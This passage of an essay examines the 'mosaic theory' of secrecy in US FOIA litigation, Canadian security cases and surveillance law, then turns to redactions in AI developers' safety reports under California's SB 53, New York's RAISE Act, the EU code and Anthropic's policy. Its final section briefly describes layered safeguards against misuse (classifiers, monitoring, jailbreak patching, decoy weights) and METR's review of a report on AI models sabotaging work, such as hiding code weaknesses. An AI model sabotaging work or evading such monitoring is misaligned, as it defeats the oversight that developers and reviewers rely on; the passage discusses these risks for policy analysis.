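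That logic is sound, but the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia still rejected the policy in *Shapiro v. U.S. Department of Justice* (2016). Judge Randolph Moss held that FOIA allows agencies to withhold exempt records, and the FBI conceded that most of the slips weren't exempt. He added that the FBI was not making a mosaic claim, "nor could it". The FBI wanted to withhold the harmless slips as "a haystack in which to hide" the sensitive ones, and did not argue that the harmless slips became exempt in combination with other records.

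This distinction is clearer legally than logically, because releasing the harmless slips does help a requester find the others by elimination, much as official denials narrowed down the encryption weakness. The better objection is that the policy would have withheld hundreds of harmless records to protect each sensitive one, and Moss thought only Congress could authorise that.

The FBI then told the court that it had abandoned the policy almost ten months earlier. David Hardy, who ran the FBI's records section, had sworn that withholding all such slips was "the only way" to protect the secret files. By the time Moss heard argument, the FBI was withholding slips only if the original request had produced no records or a refusal to say whether any existed. When Moss asked the FBI's lawyer whether it had considered narrower approaches, the lawyer didn't know. A judge who deferred to Hardy would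 have upheld a policy that the FBI no longer thought necessary.

The FBI then made a narrower claim, covering only the 42 of Shapiro's 58 earlier requests that it had answered by saying it had no records. These requests concerned animal-rights extremism, and Shapiro had made hundreds of others about connected people and groups. After reading secret affidavits, Moss accepted in a further opinion in March 2017 that someone could combine the search slips to learn where the FBI was and wasn't investigating. He described the FBI's burden as "modest", but also warned that the mosaic theory has "little or no limit" at one level, because information about almost anything an agency does could reveal something when combined with other information.

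The same opinion shows that a judge can accept a mosaic argument without accepting every withholding an agency bases on it. The FBI wanted to withhold file numbers, which contain codes for the type of crime and the office that opened the case. It feared that extremists could use them to make a "heat map" of where investigations were common. Moss agreed that this was possible in theory, but could not tell from the evidence whether all 122 pages at issue posed that risk. The requesters had suggested removing only the office codes, without which extremists could not make the map. In a later ruling, *Shapiro v. Department of Justice*, Moss (2020) ordered the FBI to submit some of its records on the "collection and analysis of information" for private inspection.

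Claims of harm that don't involve a mosaic can fail for similar reasons. In 2019 another Washington judge rejected some of the FBI's redactions in a case brought by CNN, because the FBI had "provided no line of reasoning" linking release of the redacted text to any damage to foreign relations. Neither judge needed to know more than the FBI about the danger to see that it had claimed too much in the first case and skipped a step in its argument in the second.

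### Foreseeable harm

With the FOIA Improvement Act of 2016, Congress tried to make agencies better explain why they withhold records. An agency may now withhold a record only if it "reasonably foresees that disclosure would harm an interest protected by an exemption", or if another law prohibits disclosure. The agency can no longer withhold a record just because the record fits the description in an exemption.

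The D.C. Circuit applied this requirement in *Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press v. FBI* (2021), a case about records of FBI agents posing as journalists. Much of the dispute concerned drafts and internal discussions, which agencies had long withheld on the general argument that officials speak less freely if the public may read their words. The court required a concrete explanation of how releasing the specific material would cause harm in its context.

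The requirement seems to have changed security cases much less than cases about internal discussions, even though a typical mosaic paragraph, which names neither the adversary nor the other pieces of information, looks vulnerable to it. The wording of the law helps explain why. It makes an exception for disclosures that another law prohibits, which covers much of Exemption 3, including the kind of claim that succeeded in *Halperin* and *Sims*. Exemption 1 already requires that disclosing a classified record threaten identifiable damage, and Exemption 7(A) already requires that interference be reasonably likely, so the new requirement adds little for those records.

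Two decisions from 2021 that the Justice Department cites in its guide illustrate this. In a case brought by The Washington Post against the inspector general for Afghan reconstruction, a district judge applied the new requirement to classified records and found that the agency's submissions met it. In a case brought by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the D.C. Circuit considered a CIA refusal to say whether it had certain records. The court rejected the argument that the CIA must show that an answer would do harm in every reasonably plausible circumstance. That standard would be too strict, since hardly any prediction could meet it. Judges can still require an agency to describe one plausible circumstance in detail, and the 2021 reading of the statute gives them a good basis for doing so.

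### How often agencies win

Individual cases can't show whether judges usually examine affidavits closely. Perlin tried to measure this for Exemption 1 by collecting decisions published after the Obama administration's December 2009 order. The study covered every relevant case found outside the D.C. Circuit and a random sample from within it. A decision that dealt with several sets of records could count as several entries, and there were 106 entries in total.

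Perlin scored the government's affidavits and index in each entry from 0 to 3, without looking at who had won. A 0 meant they were clearly inadequate by the courts' own standard, for example because an official had merely asserted that release would damage national security. A 3 meant the official had described a concrete harm and explained how release would cause it. Perlin gave the government the benefit of the doubt in close cases. Ten students also scored a random set, and their average scores matched Perlin's.

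| Quality of the government's submission | Entries | Court upheld the secrecy | Court asked for more or left it undecided | Court ruled against the government |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 (clearly inadequate) | 21 | 16 (76%) | 3 | 2 |
| 1 | 26 | 18 (69%) | 7 | 1 |
| 2 | 18 | 15 (83%) | 3 | 0 |
| 3 (clearly adequate) | 41 | 35 (85%) | 4 | 2 |
| All | 106 | 84 (79%) | 17 | 5 |

The first row is the most important. In all 21 of its cases, judges could have asked for a better affidavit at little risk to anyone, but they did so or otherwise held back in only three. The government won 16 times with submissions that Perlin judged clearly below the courts' own standard.

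Perlin also concluded that quality made no statistically significant difference to the outcome, but the groups are too small for this to be strong evidence that quality doesn't matter. The government won 9 percentage points more often in the 41 entries with clearly adequate submissions than in the 21 with clearly inadequate ones. A rough 95% confidence interval for that difference runs from −12 to +30 points, so the data are compatible with quality having either no effect or a large one.

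The study can't show how many of the records deserved protection. A badly written affidavit may concern a real secret, and the sample excludes cases in which the agency gave in and released the records. The study also covers all kinds of classified records, so the success rate for mosaic claims alone could differ. But it undermines a common argument for deference, that judges at least insist on a specific explanation before they defer. Fewer than two-fifths of the submissions were clearly adequate, and the others usually succeeded too.

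### What the holder knows better

The best argument for deference is that the marginal harm of a disclosure depends on what the adversary already knows, which in security cases is often secret too. The CIA may know from an informant that a foreign service has identified two of the three people at a meeting. A bill that places a lawyer in the same city that week would then be dangerous, but no judge could tell why from reading it. An agency can also see what other offices are about to release, while a judge sees one dispute at a time.

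A court that wrongly lets an agency withhold a record can also order its release later, but nobody can recall a record once a foreign intelligence service has it. If the possible harm is grave enough, it makes sense to favour secrecy even when the agency is probably wrong. Congress seems to have had some of this in mind in 1974 when it recognised that security agencies have "unique insights" into the effects of disclosure.

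Late disclosure is often a poor substitute for timely disclosure, which weakens the argument about mistakes. A detainee's family needs to know where he is now, and voters can't use a record that arrives after the election. The argument from knowledge is better, but it holds only if the official applied that knowledge to the record in question. Nobody had applied expertise about the rescue mission to the news report that DoD withheld. In his affidavit about the detainees, Watson addressed a different question, and the FBI had stopped believing that its blanket policy was necessary. In each case the agency knew more than the judge, but its refusal didn't reflect that knowledge.

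Deference is easier to justify if judges divide the claim into parts. The agency can better assess what an adversary already has and how much damage a given discovery would do. A judge can decide as well as anyone whether the discovery follows from the pieces, whether the record is already public, whether the agency has released similar records itself, and whether withholding part of the record would be enough. In Halperin, the court needed to check whether the discovery followed from the lawyers' fees. In the detainee case, it needed to check whether the release dates could be protected by withholding only part of the record. Neither check would have required the judges to overrule an official about terrorism or espionage.

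Secret affidavits make this division practical, since an agency can tell the judge about the other pieces without telling the requester. But a judge who hears only one side may miss a weakness that the requester would have spotted. Tatel was still willing to accept a secret affidavit about the detainees, and he thought an explanation of why the government had named some and not others would probably deserve deference once an official gave it under oath.

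## Whether a mosaic claim can be tested

Under Premise 4, the holder of the information decides how dangerous it is, partly on the ground that nobody else can check the holder's claim. How far others can check the claim depends mostly on how the holder words it. A secret affidavit, for example, helps a judge only if the official who writes it says something that could turn out to be wrong.

### Pozen's objections

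Pozen, who accepts the theory itself, was still a law student at Yale when he published his 2005 article. People always look for links between the facts they receive, he said in an interview for WNYC Studios' *Sum of Its Parts*, so every secrecy case is a mosaic case at heart. His argument against the agencies runs roughly as follows:

1. Almost any fact could complete a picture for somebody, so the theory has no natural limit.
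2. Agencies can rely on it without saying who the adversary is or what the picture would show.
3. A requester therefore has nothing definite to disprove.
4. An official with weak reasons for secrecy will find such an argument attractive.
5. So judges should examine mosaic claims more closely than they do.

Pozen wanted judges to accept plausible mosaic claims and reject unrealistic ones, as the judge in *Gerstein* had done, but he didn't ask them to stop deferring to the government. He said no other requester had beaten a mosaic claim under FOIA, but acknowledged that the government wins most national-security cases anyway.

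Canadian judges have also worried that the theory has no limit. In *Khadr v. Canada (Attorney General)* (2008), Judge Richard Mosley of the Federal Court cited Pozen and Christina Wells, a law professor at the University of Missouri, and warned that the theory, taken to its extreme, would justify withholding everything. An American agency can reply that the executive order already sets a limit, because it requires damage that an official can describe and reasonably expect, and hardly any of the pictures a fact could complete would cause such damage. The reply is fair, but an agency that makes it concedes that the theory can't justify a refusal without some evidence of how likely the damage is.

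Jaffer's distinction between the theory as a description and as an argument supports the same conclusion. Jaffer found the theory in disputes over collecting information as well as withholding it, and the same description could support hiding a record from an enemy or gathering more records about that enemy. To justify a refusal, an agency also needs facts about the particular record, which somebody could check.

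Whether a requester can disprove a mosaic claim depends on its wording. Suppose an agency withholds the date of a report, saying that a hostile reader could combine it with other information to learn about the agency's sources. No evidence could show that this is false, because even if nobody has done it in thirty years, somebody still might.

Now suppose the agency says that the report repeats remarks six guests heard at an extremist group's dinner. The report is dated 5 May, the day after the dinner, and five of the guests spent that day together, so the group could work out that the sixth had met an agent. This claim could easily be wrong, because forty people might have heard the remarks, or one of the five might have slipped out to make a phone call.

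The agency has good reason not to say this in public, because the group would learn that one of its guests was an informant. Telling a judge in private avoids that problem, but the judge doesn't know the group and can't easily work out which details its members would notice.

Judge Denis Pelletier of Canada's Federal Court of Appeal acknowledged both difficulties in a 2007 case about Momin Khawaja, whom prosecutors had charged with terrorism offences over a planned attack in Britain. Khawaja argued that it was unconstitutional for the government to defend its secrecy claims to a judge without Khawaja present. Pelletier observed that a judge can decide alone whether a lawyer's advice to a client is confidential, because judges know the subject. But judges need help to tell what an innocuous-looking fact is worth to an enemy, he said, and the government can give that help only in private.

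In Pelletier's example, an official might tell a judge privately that an agent's notes would let a reader infer that a certain man had a source in a certain group. In Khawaja's presence, the official could say only that some lines on a page might reveal a source, and the judge would have little to question. Pelletier therefore thought that private hearings increased scrutiny, because the judge could "ask specific questions and expect specific answers". The public can't test a mosaic claim because the other pieces need protection, but an agency should still make a claim that a judge can test.

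Pozen's worry about officials with weak reasons is harder to confirm. Charles Davis, a journalism professor, found that more and more agencies were using the theory, according to the University of Missouri's *Government Secrecy Claims Too Broad, MU Study Finds* (2011). His main complaint, as summarised by an interviewer for Defense Media Network, was that the theory is too ambiguous to restrain the officials who invoke it. But more frequent use doesn't prove abuse, because agencies also had more reason to fear mosaics as records moved online and became easier to search. Somebody would have to check a sample of the claims to tell whether the abuse or the danger was growing, which is impossible when the claims are vague.

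Wells has criticised how courts respond once they accept that there is a danger. In 2010 a federal appeals court dismissed a lawsuit by former prisoners against Jeppesen Dataplan, a Boeing subsidiary they accused of arranging flights for the CIA's secret transfers of prisoners, because the case might have revealed state secrets. In a statement from the University of Missouri, Wells said the court should have let the government withhold certain information without dismissing the whole case. A defender of the ruling could answer that a trial is hard to censor piece by piece, since lawyers ask unexpected questions and the pattern of objections can reveal which subjects are secret. That argument is much weaker for a written record, because an official can read all of it before deciding what to remove.

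### Closed hearings in New Jersey and Michigan

On 21 September 2001 Michael Creppy, the chief immigration judge, ordered immigration judges to close every deportation hearing that the government considered of "special interest" to its investigation of the September 11 attacks. The judges had to keep out the press, the public and the detainee's family, and could not confirm that a case was on the docket. Newspapers in two states sued, and in 2002 two federal appeals courts reached opposite conclusions about the order.

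*Detroit Free Press v. Ashcroft* arose from the deportation hearings of Rabih Haddad, who had helped found an Islamic charity and had overstayed a tourist visa. In August the Sixth Circuit held that the public has a constitutional right to attend deportation hearings, so the government needed specific findings to justify closing one. The judges accepted that preventing terrorism could justify closure and that an enemy might piece together information from open hearings. But they saw no reason the government couldn't make its case one hearing at a time, and feared that if speculation about mosaics were enough, the government could close almost anything. They also noted that Creppy's order left Haddad and his lawyers free to repeat what they had heard.

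In October the Third Circuit upheld the blanket closure by two votes to one, in *North Jersey Media Group v. Ashcroft*. The majority found no constitutional right to attend, so the government needed only a credible reason for secrecy. The majority found one in a declaration by Dale Watson of the FBI, who warned that terrorists could compare several detainees' routes into the country and learn which ones worked, even though a single route might reveal little. The government added that immigration judges would fail to see the danger in seemingly trivial facts, so deciding case by case would not protect such facts.

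Pozen told WNYC Studios that this was perhaps the most egregious use of the theory. He objected that the court had let the government close a whole class of hearings without considering the issues in any one of them. The court said it could not see the mosaic, and Pozen asked why it should be less able to see it than any other body. His question overstates the point a little, because the FBI had information that the judges lacked, such as the results of its other interviews. But judges could have asked to see that information in private. Immigration judges work for the Justice Department, which in May 2002 had authorised them to take sensitive evidence under seal and forbid detainees to repeat it.

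A blanket rule does avoid revealing which detainees matter, as closing only the important hearings would. The FBI later claimed the same advantage for its policy on search slips. But the advantage was limited here because Creppy's order already separated the "special interest" cases from ordinary ones.

Watson's own example shows how case-by-case proof could have worked. It identifies an adversary, some pieces of information and an inference. It is a good reason to close the part of a hearing that deals with an unusual route into the country, but not to close the hearing of somebody like Haddad, who had come on a tourist visa. Most of the September 11 hijackers had also entered on tourist visas, so terrorists already knew this route worked.

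### Canada asks for "something further"

When the Canadian government wants to keep security information out of a court case, a Federal Court judge applies a three-part test. The person seeking the information must show that it is relevant. The government must then show that releasing it would injure international relations, national defence or national security. If the government shows this, the judge decides whether the public interest in disclosure outweighs the injury. This last step requires the judge to consider premise 5, which American courts can skip under Exemptions 1 and 3.

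Mosley applied these steps to Khawaja's case earlier in 2007. The government relied on the "mosaic effect". A Canadian court had explained this effect in 1989 by describing an "informed reader", someone who understands security matters, belongs to a group that poses a threat and knows details about the group that the security service may not. Such a reader might combine an innocuous fact with those details to form a picture that the service can't see.

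Mosley agreed, but pointed out that it is difficult to see information as that reader would. He concluded that the mosaic effect alone would not usually justify withholding an innocuous-looking fact. The government had to assert "something further" about why it should withhold that particular fact. A higher court later reversed part of his decision, but Pelletier quoted this passage and called it instructive.

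American courts have usually treated the same difficulty as a reason to defer. Mosley's response makes more sense, because the security service faces the difficulty too. If its officials don't know what the informed reader knows, they are also guessing what that reader could infer. They may guess better than a judge, but they should be able to explain the basis for their guess.

Mosley also showed that a judge can learn a lot by questioning witnesses. Officials had blacked out the name of the Canadian Security Intelligence Service (CSIS) in a table of the sources that police had checked for information about a possible threat. Any reader would expect CSIS to be in such a table, and the witnesses couldn't explain to his satisfaction how confirming it would do harm. The officials had relied on a rule about confidences between agencies, not the mosaic effect, but a judge could also ask how disclosure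 would do harm when officials make a mosaic claim.

The other 2007 decision, *Canada (Attorney General) v. Canada (Commission of Inquiry)*, concerned Maher Arar, a Syrian-Canadian whom American officials arrested at a New York airport and sent to Syria, where he spent nearly a year in prison and was tortured. A public inquiry examined what Canadian officials had done, and the government objected to publishing about 1,500 words of its report. Judge Simon Noël of the Federal Court allowed some of the passages to be published and kept others secret. He noted that the law protects information that "would" cause injury if released, so the injury must be probable, not merely speculative. He also agreed with Mosley that alleging a mosaic effect was not enough, and he required evidence from the particular file.

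One passage released that August quoted a CSIS official who remarked in October 2002 that the Americans would probably like to get Arar to Jordan, where they could "have their way with him". Readers needed that sentence to judge what Canadian officials had suspected about his treatment.

The Canadian standard isn't very hard to meet. Judges still give the attorney general's assessment considerable weight and should accept it if it is reasonable. The attorney general can also override an order to disclose. In *Khadr*, Mosley accepted that releasing most of the disputed information would do harm, but he gave the lawyers a summary for use in that case only. A court can't do that if it considers only full release or complete secrecy.

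British guidance is similar. The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces the UK's Freedom of Information Act, lets public bodies consider what someone could learn by combining the requested information with other information, especially information that is already public. But where an exemption depends on harm, the public body must show that disclosure would cause, or be likely to cause, harm of some substance. If the other pieces are already public, the body can usually name them without giving anything away, and the requester can then check whether they can be combined as the body claims.

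### When the government does the assembling

The US government has argued against a form of premise 1 in surveillance cases. Police in Washington attached a GPS tracker to the car of Antoine Jones, a suspected drug dealer, and recorded its movements for 28 days. The government said this was not a search, because anyone could have seen each journey from the street.

In *United States v. Maynard* (2010), the D.C. Circuit disagreed. It reasoned that a stranger might see one trip but nobody would see a month of them, and that the whole month reveals things no single trip does, such as whether the driver goes to church every week. The Cato Institute noted the irony that this reasoning rests on the theory the government uses to resist FOIA requests. The court quoted the sentence about trivial facts from *Marchetti*, which it took from *Sims*.

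The full court declined to rehear the case. In dissent, Judge Sentelle wrote that "[t]he sum of an infinite number of zero-value parts is also zero". Quist had made the same argument against classifying compilations. But Sentelle had written the 2003 opinion that let the government withhold the detainees' names because terrorists could learn more from the complete list than from its parts.

The government and Sentelle have a partial defence, because the two kinds of case involve different questions. Under FOIA, a court asks whether a reader could learn something harmful. In a surveillance case, it asks whether the police carried out a "search" in the constitutional sense, and Sentelle took an earlier Supreme Court decision to mean that people have no legal expectation of privacy on public roads. Someone could believe that a month of tracking reveals a great deal and still think the Constitution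 doesn't forbid it.

The government also argued that police couldn't tell in advance on which day their tracking would become a search. That is a real difficulty, but it also arises with the 500 missile silos, where nobody can say which added location makes the list secret. The government doesn't consider the difficulty a reason to stop classifying compilations.

The government can want to win both kinds of case without contradicting itself, as long as it doesn't rely on the claim that harmless parts always make a harmless whole. The Supreme Court decided for Jones in 2012 because the police had physically attached the tracker to the car, which left the mosaic question open. Just Security reports that separate opinions by Justices Alito and Sotomayor supported some version of the mosaic approach.

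The government also treats aggregation as valuable in its own intelligence work. According to the national-security blog emptywheel, the NSA explained to the surveillance court in August 2008 how it linked separate identifiers so that it could trace contacts from all of them.

*The Mosaic Theory in Individual Rights Litigation* (2012) describes how the government used mosaics to defeat habeas petitions, in which prisoners at Guantánamo Bay asked courts to rule that their detention was unlawful. In these cases the government itself put the pieces together, arguing that several weak items of evidence, such as a journey and a stay at a certain guesthouse, could together show that a man belonged to a terrorist group.

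In 2009 Judge Gladys Kessler tested such a mosaic in the case of Alla Ali Bin Ali Ahmed, a Yemeni prisoner. She examined the reliability of each item and the links between them, found both weak and ordered the government to arrange his release. A year later, in another prisoner's case, the D.C. Circuit reversed her for considering items too much in isolation. The courts disagreed about method, but both treated a mosaic as something a judge could see. Much of the evidence was classified, and lawyers with security clearances read it and argued about it for the prisoners. The same arrangement could work for a mosaic that the government fears somebody else will assemble.

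### What a testable claim contains

A testable claim specifies the adversary, the other pieces of information the adversary would combine with the withheld one, the inference this would allow, the harm that would result, and the date or event after which the claim lapses. The table puts the claim about the dinner guests in this form, beside the kind of wording agencies often use.

| Part of the claim | Vague version | Testable version |
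|---|---|---|
| Adversary | Hostile actors | The leaders of the extremist group |
| Other pieces | Other available information | Who was at the dinner, and where each guest was on 5 May |
| Inference | Something about our sources | The sixth guest met an agent on 5 May |
| Harm | Damage to national security | The group would probably kill the informant |
| Lapse | None | The informant has left the group and is safe |

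A judge could check all five parts in private. Canadian judges can appoint an *amicus curiae* (friend of the court), an independent lawyer who reads the secret evidence and argues against the government. Mosley had one in *Khadr*. The lawyer partly makes up for the requester's absence, though the requester may know things about the group that the lawyer doesn't.

The judge can ask the agency for evidence that the adversary group still exists, would see the report and has tried to find informants before. The agency doesn't have to prove that the group is looking for this particular informant. If the agency fears a type of reader instead of a known group, it can describe the type. A claim about a foreign intelligence service with a thousand analysts needs different evidence from a claim about a group of six people, and a judge can't tell from an affidavit that mentions only "hostile actors"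 which kind of adversary the agency means.

**The other pieces.** The agency shows the judge how it knows who was at the dinner and where the guests went afterwards. Sometimes it won't know exactly what an adversary has, which the Canadian idea of the informed reader allows for, but it can still say what kind of fact the adversary would need and why the adversary would probably have it. The judge can also ask whether the date is already public, or whether the group could learn it another way.

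A reviewer could test whether the date would help the group identify the informant. Ten cleared analysts who don't know who the informant is would get the report without its date, along with everything the group probably knows, and try to name the informant. Ten others would do the same with the date included. If six succeed without the date and seven with it, there is little sign that the date matters. If one succeeds without it and seven with it, the date probably matters a great deal, since a gap that wide would arise by chance only about one time in fifty.

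This would measure something close to marginal harm. It would also avoid a weakness of the FBI's Operation Mosaic, where it is unclear from public descriptions whether the people combining the facts already knew the answers. Twenty analysts would be far too many for a routine record, but even one who doesn't know the answer would test the claim better than an official who does. The outside bodies that review AI developers' unredacted reports could run similar tests.

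The judge has to ask how bad the harm would be and how likely it is. At present an official can describe a 2% risk and a 60% risk in the same words. Perlin proposed that agencies report a probability of harm, which would make officials think harder about each record and give judges a figure to question.

Estimating the probability would also help courts avoid the common mistake of accepting a chain of steps because each one is plausible. Suppose that for the release of the date to expose the informant, the group has to see the report, remember the guests' movements, draw the right conclusion and have no other way to reach it. If each of these has a 50% chance, given the ones before it, the chance that the release exposes the informant is only ½ × ½ × ½ × ½, or about 6%. A court that asks only for plausibility would probably accept the whole chain. It might still be right to withhold the date,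 because a 6% risk of getting somebody killed is serious and the public loses little without it. The same risk of briefly embarrassing diplomats would not justify hiding evidence of torture.

The weakness of Perlin's proposal is that officials seldom find out whether their estimates were accurate, because nobody can observe what releasing a record would have done if it stays secret. Agencies could learn something from the records that courts order them to release or that somebody leaks. If officials had estimated a 60% risk of harm for each of fifty such records and only two did any detectable harm, judges would have reason to discount the next estimate, although some harm is hard to detect.

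*Khadr* shows why a mosaic claim needs a lapse date. Canadian officials had learned that somebody paid a $500,000 bounty for the capture of Abdullah Khadr in Pakistan, and The Globe and Mail obtained this fact by accident. Mosley let the newspaper publish it because more than three years had passed, the practice of paying bounties was public knowledge, conditions in Pakistan had changed and no human source seemed to be at risk. If the agency had listed these conditions for release when it first withheld the fact, somebody could have checked them every year without a lawsuit.

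Agencies will object that they can't always predict when a fact will become harmless. Mosley accepted that security investigations seldom end neatly and that information from an old one may help with a new one. An agency in that position can set a date to review the record and say what would change its mind. For the dinner guests, that would be a change in the informant's safety. If the agency can't name anything that would change its mind, the judge should ask whether the claim is specific to this record.

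## What AI safeguard reports withhold, and why

An AI developer rarely has to defend a redaction to a judge, so outsiders can check its reasons only if it states them in the report or lets someone else read the full text. California, New York and the European Union have made rules about this, and Anthropic has written its own. The best evidence of what the redacted passages contain comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities and has read two of Anthropic's reports unredacted.

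### What the reports contain

OpenAI and Anthropic publish system cards for their major models, and Google DeepMind publishes equivalent documents called model cards. In February 2026, Anthropic added separate risk reports, which it has promised to publish every three to six months. Much of the evidence in these documents comes from tests. For example, before OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, a model that anyone can download, it tested whether an attacker could retrain the model to cross the danger thresholds in OpenAI's safety policy. METR (2025) reviewed the method and made 17 recommendations.

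Version 3.4 of Anthropic's voluntary safety policy, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect on 8 July 2026. It requires each risk report to describe how a model could contribute to a catastrophe, the evidence about the model's abilities and behaviour, and the protections and how well they work. The report must also assess the remaining risk and explain whether the benefits justify it.

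Developers can describe a kind of protection without giving its settings. In a note from October 2024, which Anthropic (2026) still keeps beside its policy, the company described four planned layers of defence against misuse:

- Access controls that vary with the user.
- Classifiers, which are models that screen requests and answers as they pass.
- Slower monitoring, in which a cheap model might scan everything and send anything suspicious to a better one.
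- A procedure for closing new jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round the safeguards.

The same note listed many security measures, including fake model weights that would reveal an intruder, but gave no error rates or alarm thresholds. Anthropic explained that it had kept the security section general to inform readers "without compromising our defenses against potential threats". A thief who reads the note learns that decoys exist but not which files they are. That may even help the company, because the thief can't be sure the stolen weights are real.

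### What the law lets developers remove

California's Senate Bill 53 (2025), or SB 53, covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It places the heaviest duties on those with annual revenues above $500 million. These developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. With each new model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments, the results, and how much outside evaluators were involved. They can put these summaries in a system card.

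A developer may remove from these documents whatever is "necessary" to obey the law or to protect national security, public safety, its own cybersecurity or its trade secrets. It must describe "the character and justification of the redaction" in the published version, as far as it can without defeating the redaction's purpose, and must keep the unredacted information for five years.

Read strictly, "necessary" could require a developer to check whether a fact is available elsewhere before redacting it, since removing a fact that anyone can find protects very little. California's legislators wrote such a test into the law's definition of catastrophic risk, which excludes information that a model gives out if a similar version is publicly accessible from a source other than an AI model. They did not spell out the same test for redactions.

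Only the state's attorney general can sue to enforce the law, for up to $1 million per violation. Readers can't challenge a redaction in court themselves, whereas someone whose FOIA request is denied can. The law doesn't require a developer to show the unredacted text to any official, so the five-year retention rule will matter mainly if the attorney general investigates. The law also bars developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they do so reasonably and in good faith. A company that redacted the bad test results and left the good ones might break that rule even if each redaction had a plausible reason.

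A larger gap is that the law requires only summaries. A developer can omit a detail from a summary without redacting anything, and then doesn't have to describe or justify the omission.

#### What the state receives

California's Office of Emergency Services gets some information that the public doesn't. Large developers must send it summaries of the risks from using their models internally, normally every three months. They must also report critical safety incidents, such as a theft of model weights that leads to an injury, within 15 days. Martinez (2025) points out that the right to redact applies only to published documents.

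SB 53 exempts incident reports, internal-risk assessments and certain whistleblowers' reports from California's public-records law, so the public can't obtain them on request. The stated reason is that they "may contain information that could threaten public safety". Some surely do, but the exemption covers all of them, so nobody has to decide whether a particular report is dangerous. The Army Corps of Engineers took the same approach when it refused to release any flood maps.

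From January 2027, the office will publish anonymised totals of the incidents it has reviewed. Because there are few large developers, readers may sometimes be able to work out which company had an incident.

#### New York and the European Union

New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The redaction clause in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) matches California's almost word for word, with the same grounds for redaction, duty to explain and five-year period. Like California, New York exempts incident reports and internal-risk assessments from its public-records law.

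The two states differ more in what they may require later. A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services can consider further reporting and publication requirements, so New York could make developers publish more without passing another law. Fines for repeated violations can reach $3 million.

The European Union relies more on its regulator. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is voluntary. The Commission says the code's safety and security chapter concerns only the few providers of the most advanced models. Signatories to that chapter report to the Commission's AI Office on each model's risks and safeguards. The public gets a shorter version, from which providers can remove sensitive commercial information and details that would weaken their safeguards if published.

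This arrangement is relevant to premise 4, that the holder is the right judge of the danger. European officials can compare the full report with the public one and ask why a passage is missing, but in California the company that made the redactions normally keeps the unredacted version.

### Anthropic's own rules

Anthropic's policy goes further than SB 53 in some respects. The company promises to minimise redactions and lists four reasons for making them:

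1. **Legal compliance**, including export controls, national security restrictions and contracts with other companies.
2. **Intellectual property**, including technical details of its models and training methods, trade secrets and other confidential business information.
3. **Public safety**, for information that somebody "could" exploit to cause harm.
4. **Privacy** of individuals.

The list is open-ended, since the policy introduces it with "include but are not limited to". Anthropic promises to disclose the existence of every redaction in the public version. It aims to justify each one briefly, but warns that many justifications will be "very high-level".

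At least 200 employees receive the unredacted report, and the rest of the staff with ordinary clearance get one with minimal redactions. They can complain, anonymously if they wish, that the public version hides too much. This is a useful check because they know the subject and can see what is missing, though they also work for the company whose secrets they would be arguing to reveal.

#### When an outsider must read the report

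Anthropic has to commission a full external review only if a report covers a "highly capable" model and is "significantly redacted".

A model is highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it has crossed the policy's threshold for automating AI research. This happens if the company's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is a plausible reason for much of the increase. A model could be dangerous in other ways long before reaching this threshold. For example, a model that could help a novice make a biological weapon wouldn't trigger a mandatory review, however much of the report on it Anthropic blacked out.

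Anthropic considers a report significantly redacted if the missing information is important enough that someone with only the public version "could not meaningfully assess whether they agree with our conclusions". It judges importance by what a reasonable outside safety researcher would think. The definition is sensible because it depends on what readers can no longer check, so a single missing number could matter more than ten missing pages. But Anthropic's own leadership and oversight bodies apply it. A report counts as significantly redacted if the chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, finds that it is.

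The trust can also ask for an external review when the two conditions aren't met, a power Anthropic added in April 2026. The trust must approve the reviewers, who must not have a financial interest in the company.

In a full review, Anthropic may withhold from the reviewers only what it must to obey the law or preserve its legal rights. It can't withhold passages merely because they are sensitive or might leak. The reviewers then publish their opinion of the report and its redactions. They can't reveal confidential information, such as a model's size or cost, but can otherwise publish what they like, including criticism of Anthropic.

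Anthropic also promises to commission an outside review, about once a year, of whether it followed the policy's main procedures. The review covers only procedure, so the reviewer might confirm that the company marked every redaction but not consider whether any was justified.

### What METR found behind the redactions

In August 2025, before these rules existed, Anthropic gave METR a draft report on the risk of sabotage by two of its models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Sabotage here means harmful action a model takes on its own, such as hiding weaknesses in code, that contributes to a later catastrophe. METR received the draft both with and without the planned redactions.

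In METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), which is dated 28 October, METR agreed that the risk was low. It judged the redactions by four criteria, which are now in Anthropic's policy:

- **Scope:** what kind of material Anthropic removed, and how much.
- **Justification:** whether the reviewer agrees with the reasons Anthropic gave in public.
- **Balance:** whether the redactions weigh the company's legitimate interests fairly against the public's interest in transparency.
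- **Materiality:** whether the missing content bears on any substantive disagreement between the reviewer and the report.

The redactions were fairly small. They covered how Anthropic filters its training data, how it trains its models, how the models differ from one generation to the next, and the state of its internal research. Anthropic had marked each redaction in the text. METR thought it useful to confirm this so that readers could trust that the company hadn't quietly cut anything else.

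Anthropic gave two general reasons for withholding the passages, preventing misuse and protecting commercially sensitive information. METR agreed that these reasons covered the passages and that publishing them would plausibly help competitors. It thought revealing any of the passages would do little for transparency or safety, or even do harm, and found the balance reasonable.

METR identified two redactions as material to its assessment. The first hid an estimate of how much more "effective compute" went into Opus 4 than into the earlier Claude Sonnet 3.7. Effective compute is the amount of computation that would have produced the same performance if the algorithms had stayed the same. Anthropic's case depended partly on Opus 4 being unreliable at complex tasks, which would be harder to believe if effective compute had increased enormously. The second redaction hid details of how Opus 4.1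 differed from Opus 4, which readers would need to judge whether the conclusions about one applied to the other.

METR thought both redactions were appropriate, even though they were material. It recommended that Anthropic summarise what was missing, and the final report disclosed that METR had received the compute estimate, along with some details about Opus 4.1. Readers therefore know that this evidence exists and that METR found it persuasive. But METR couldn't directly verify the compute estimates either, so readers are trusting its judgement of figures it had to take from Anthropic.

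#### Five redactions in 2026

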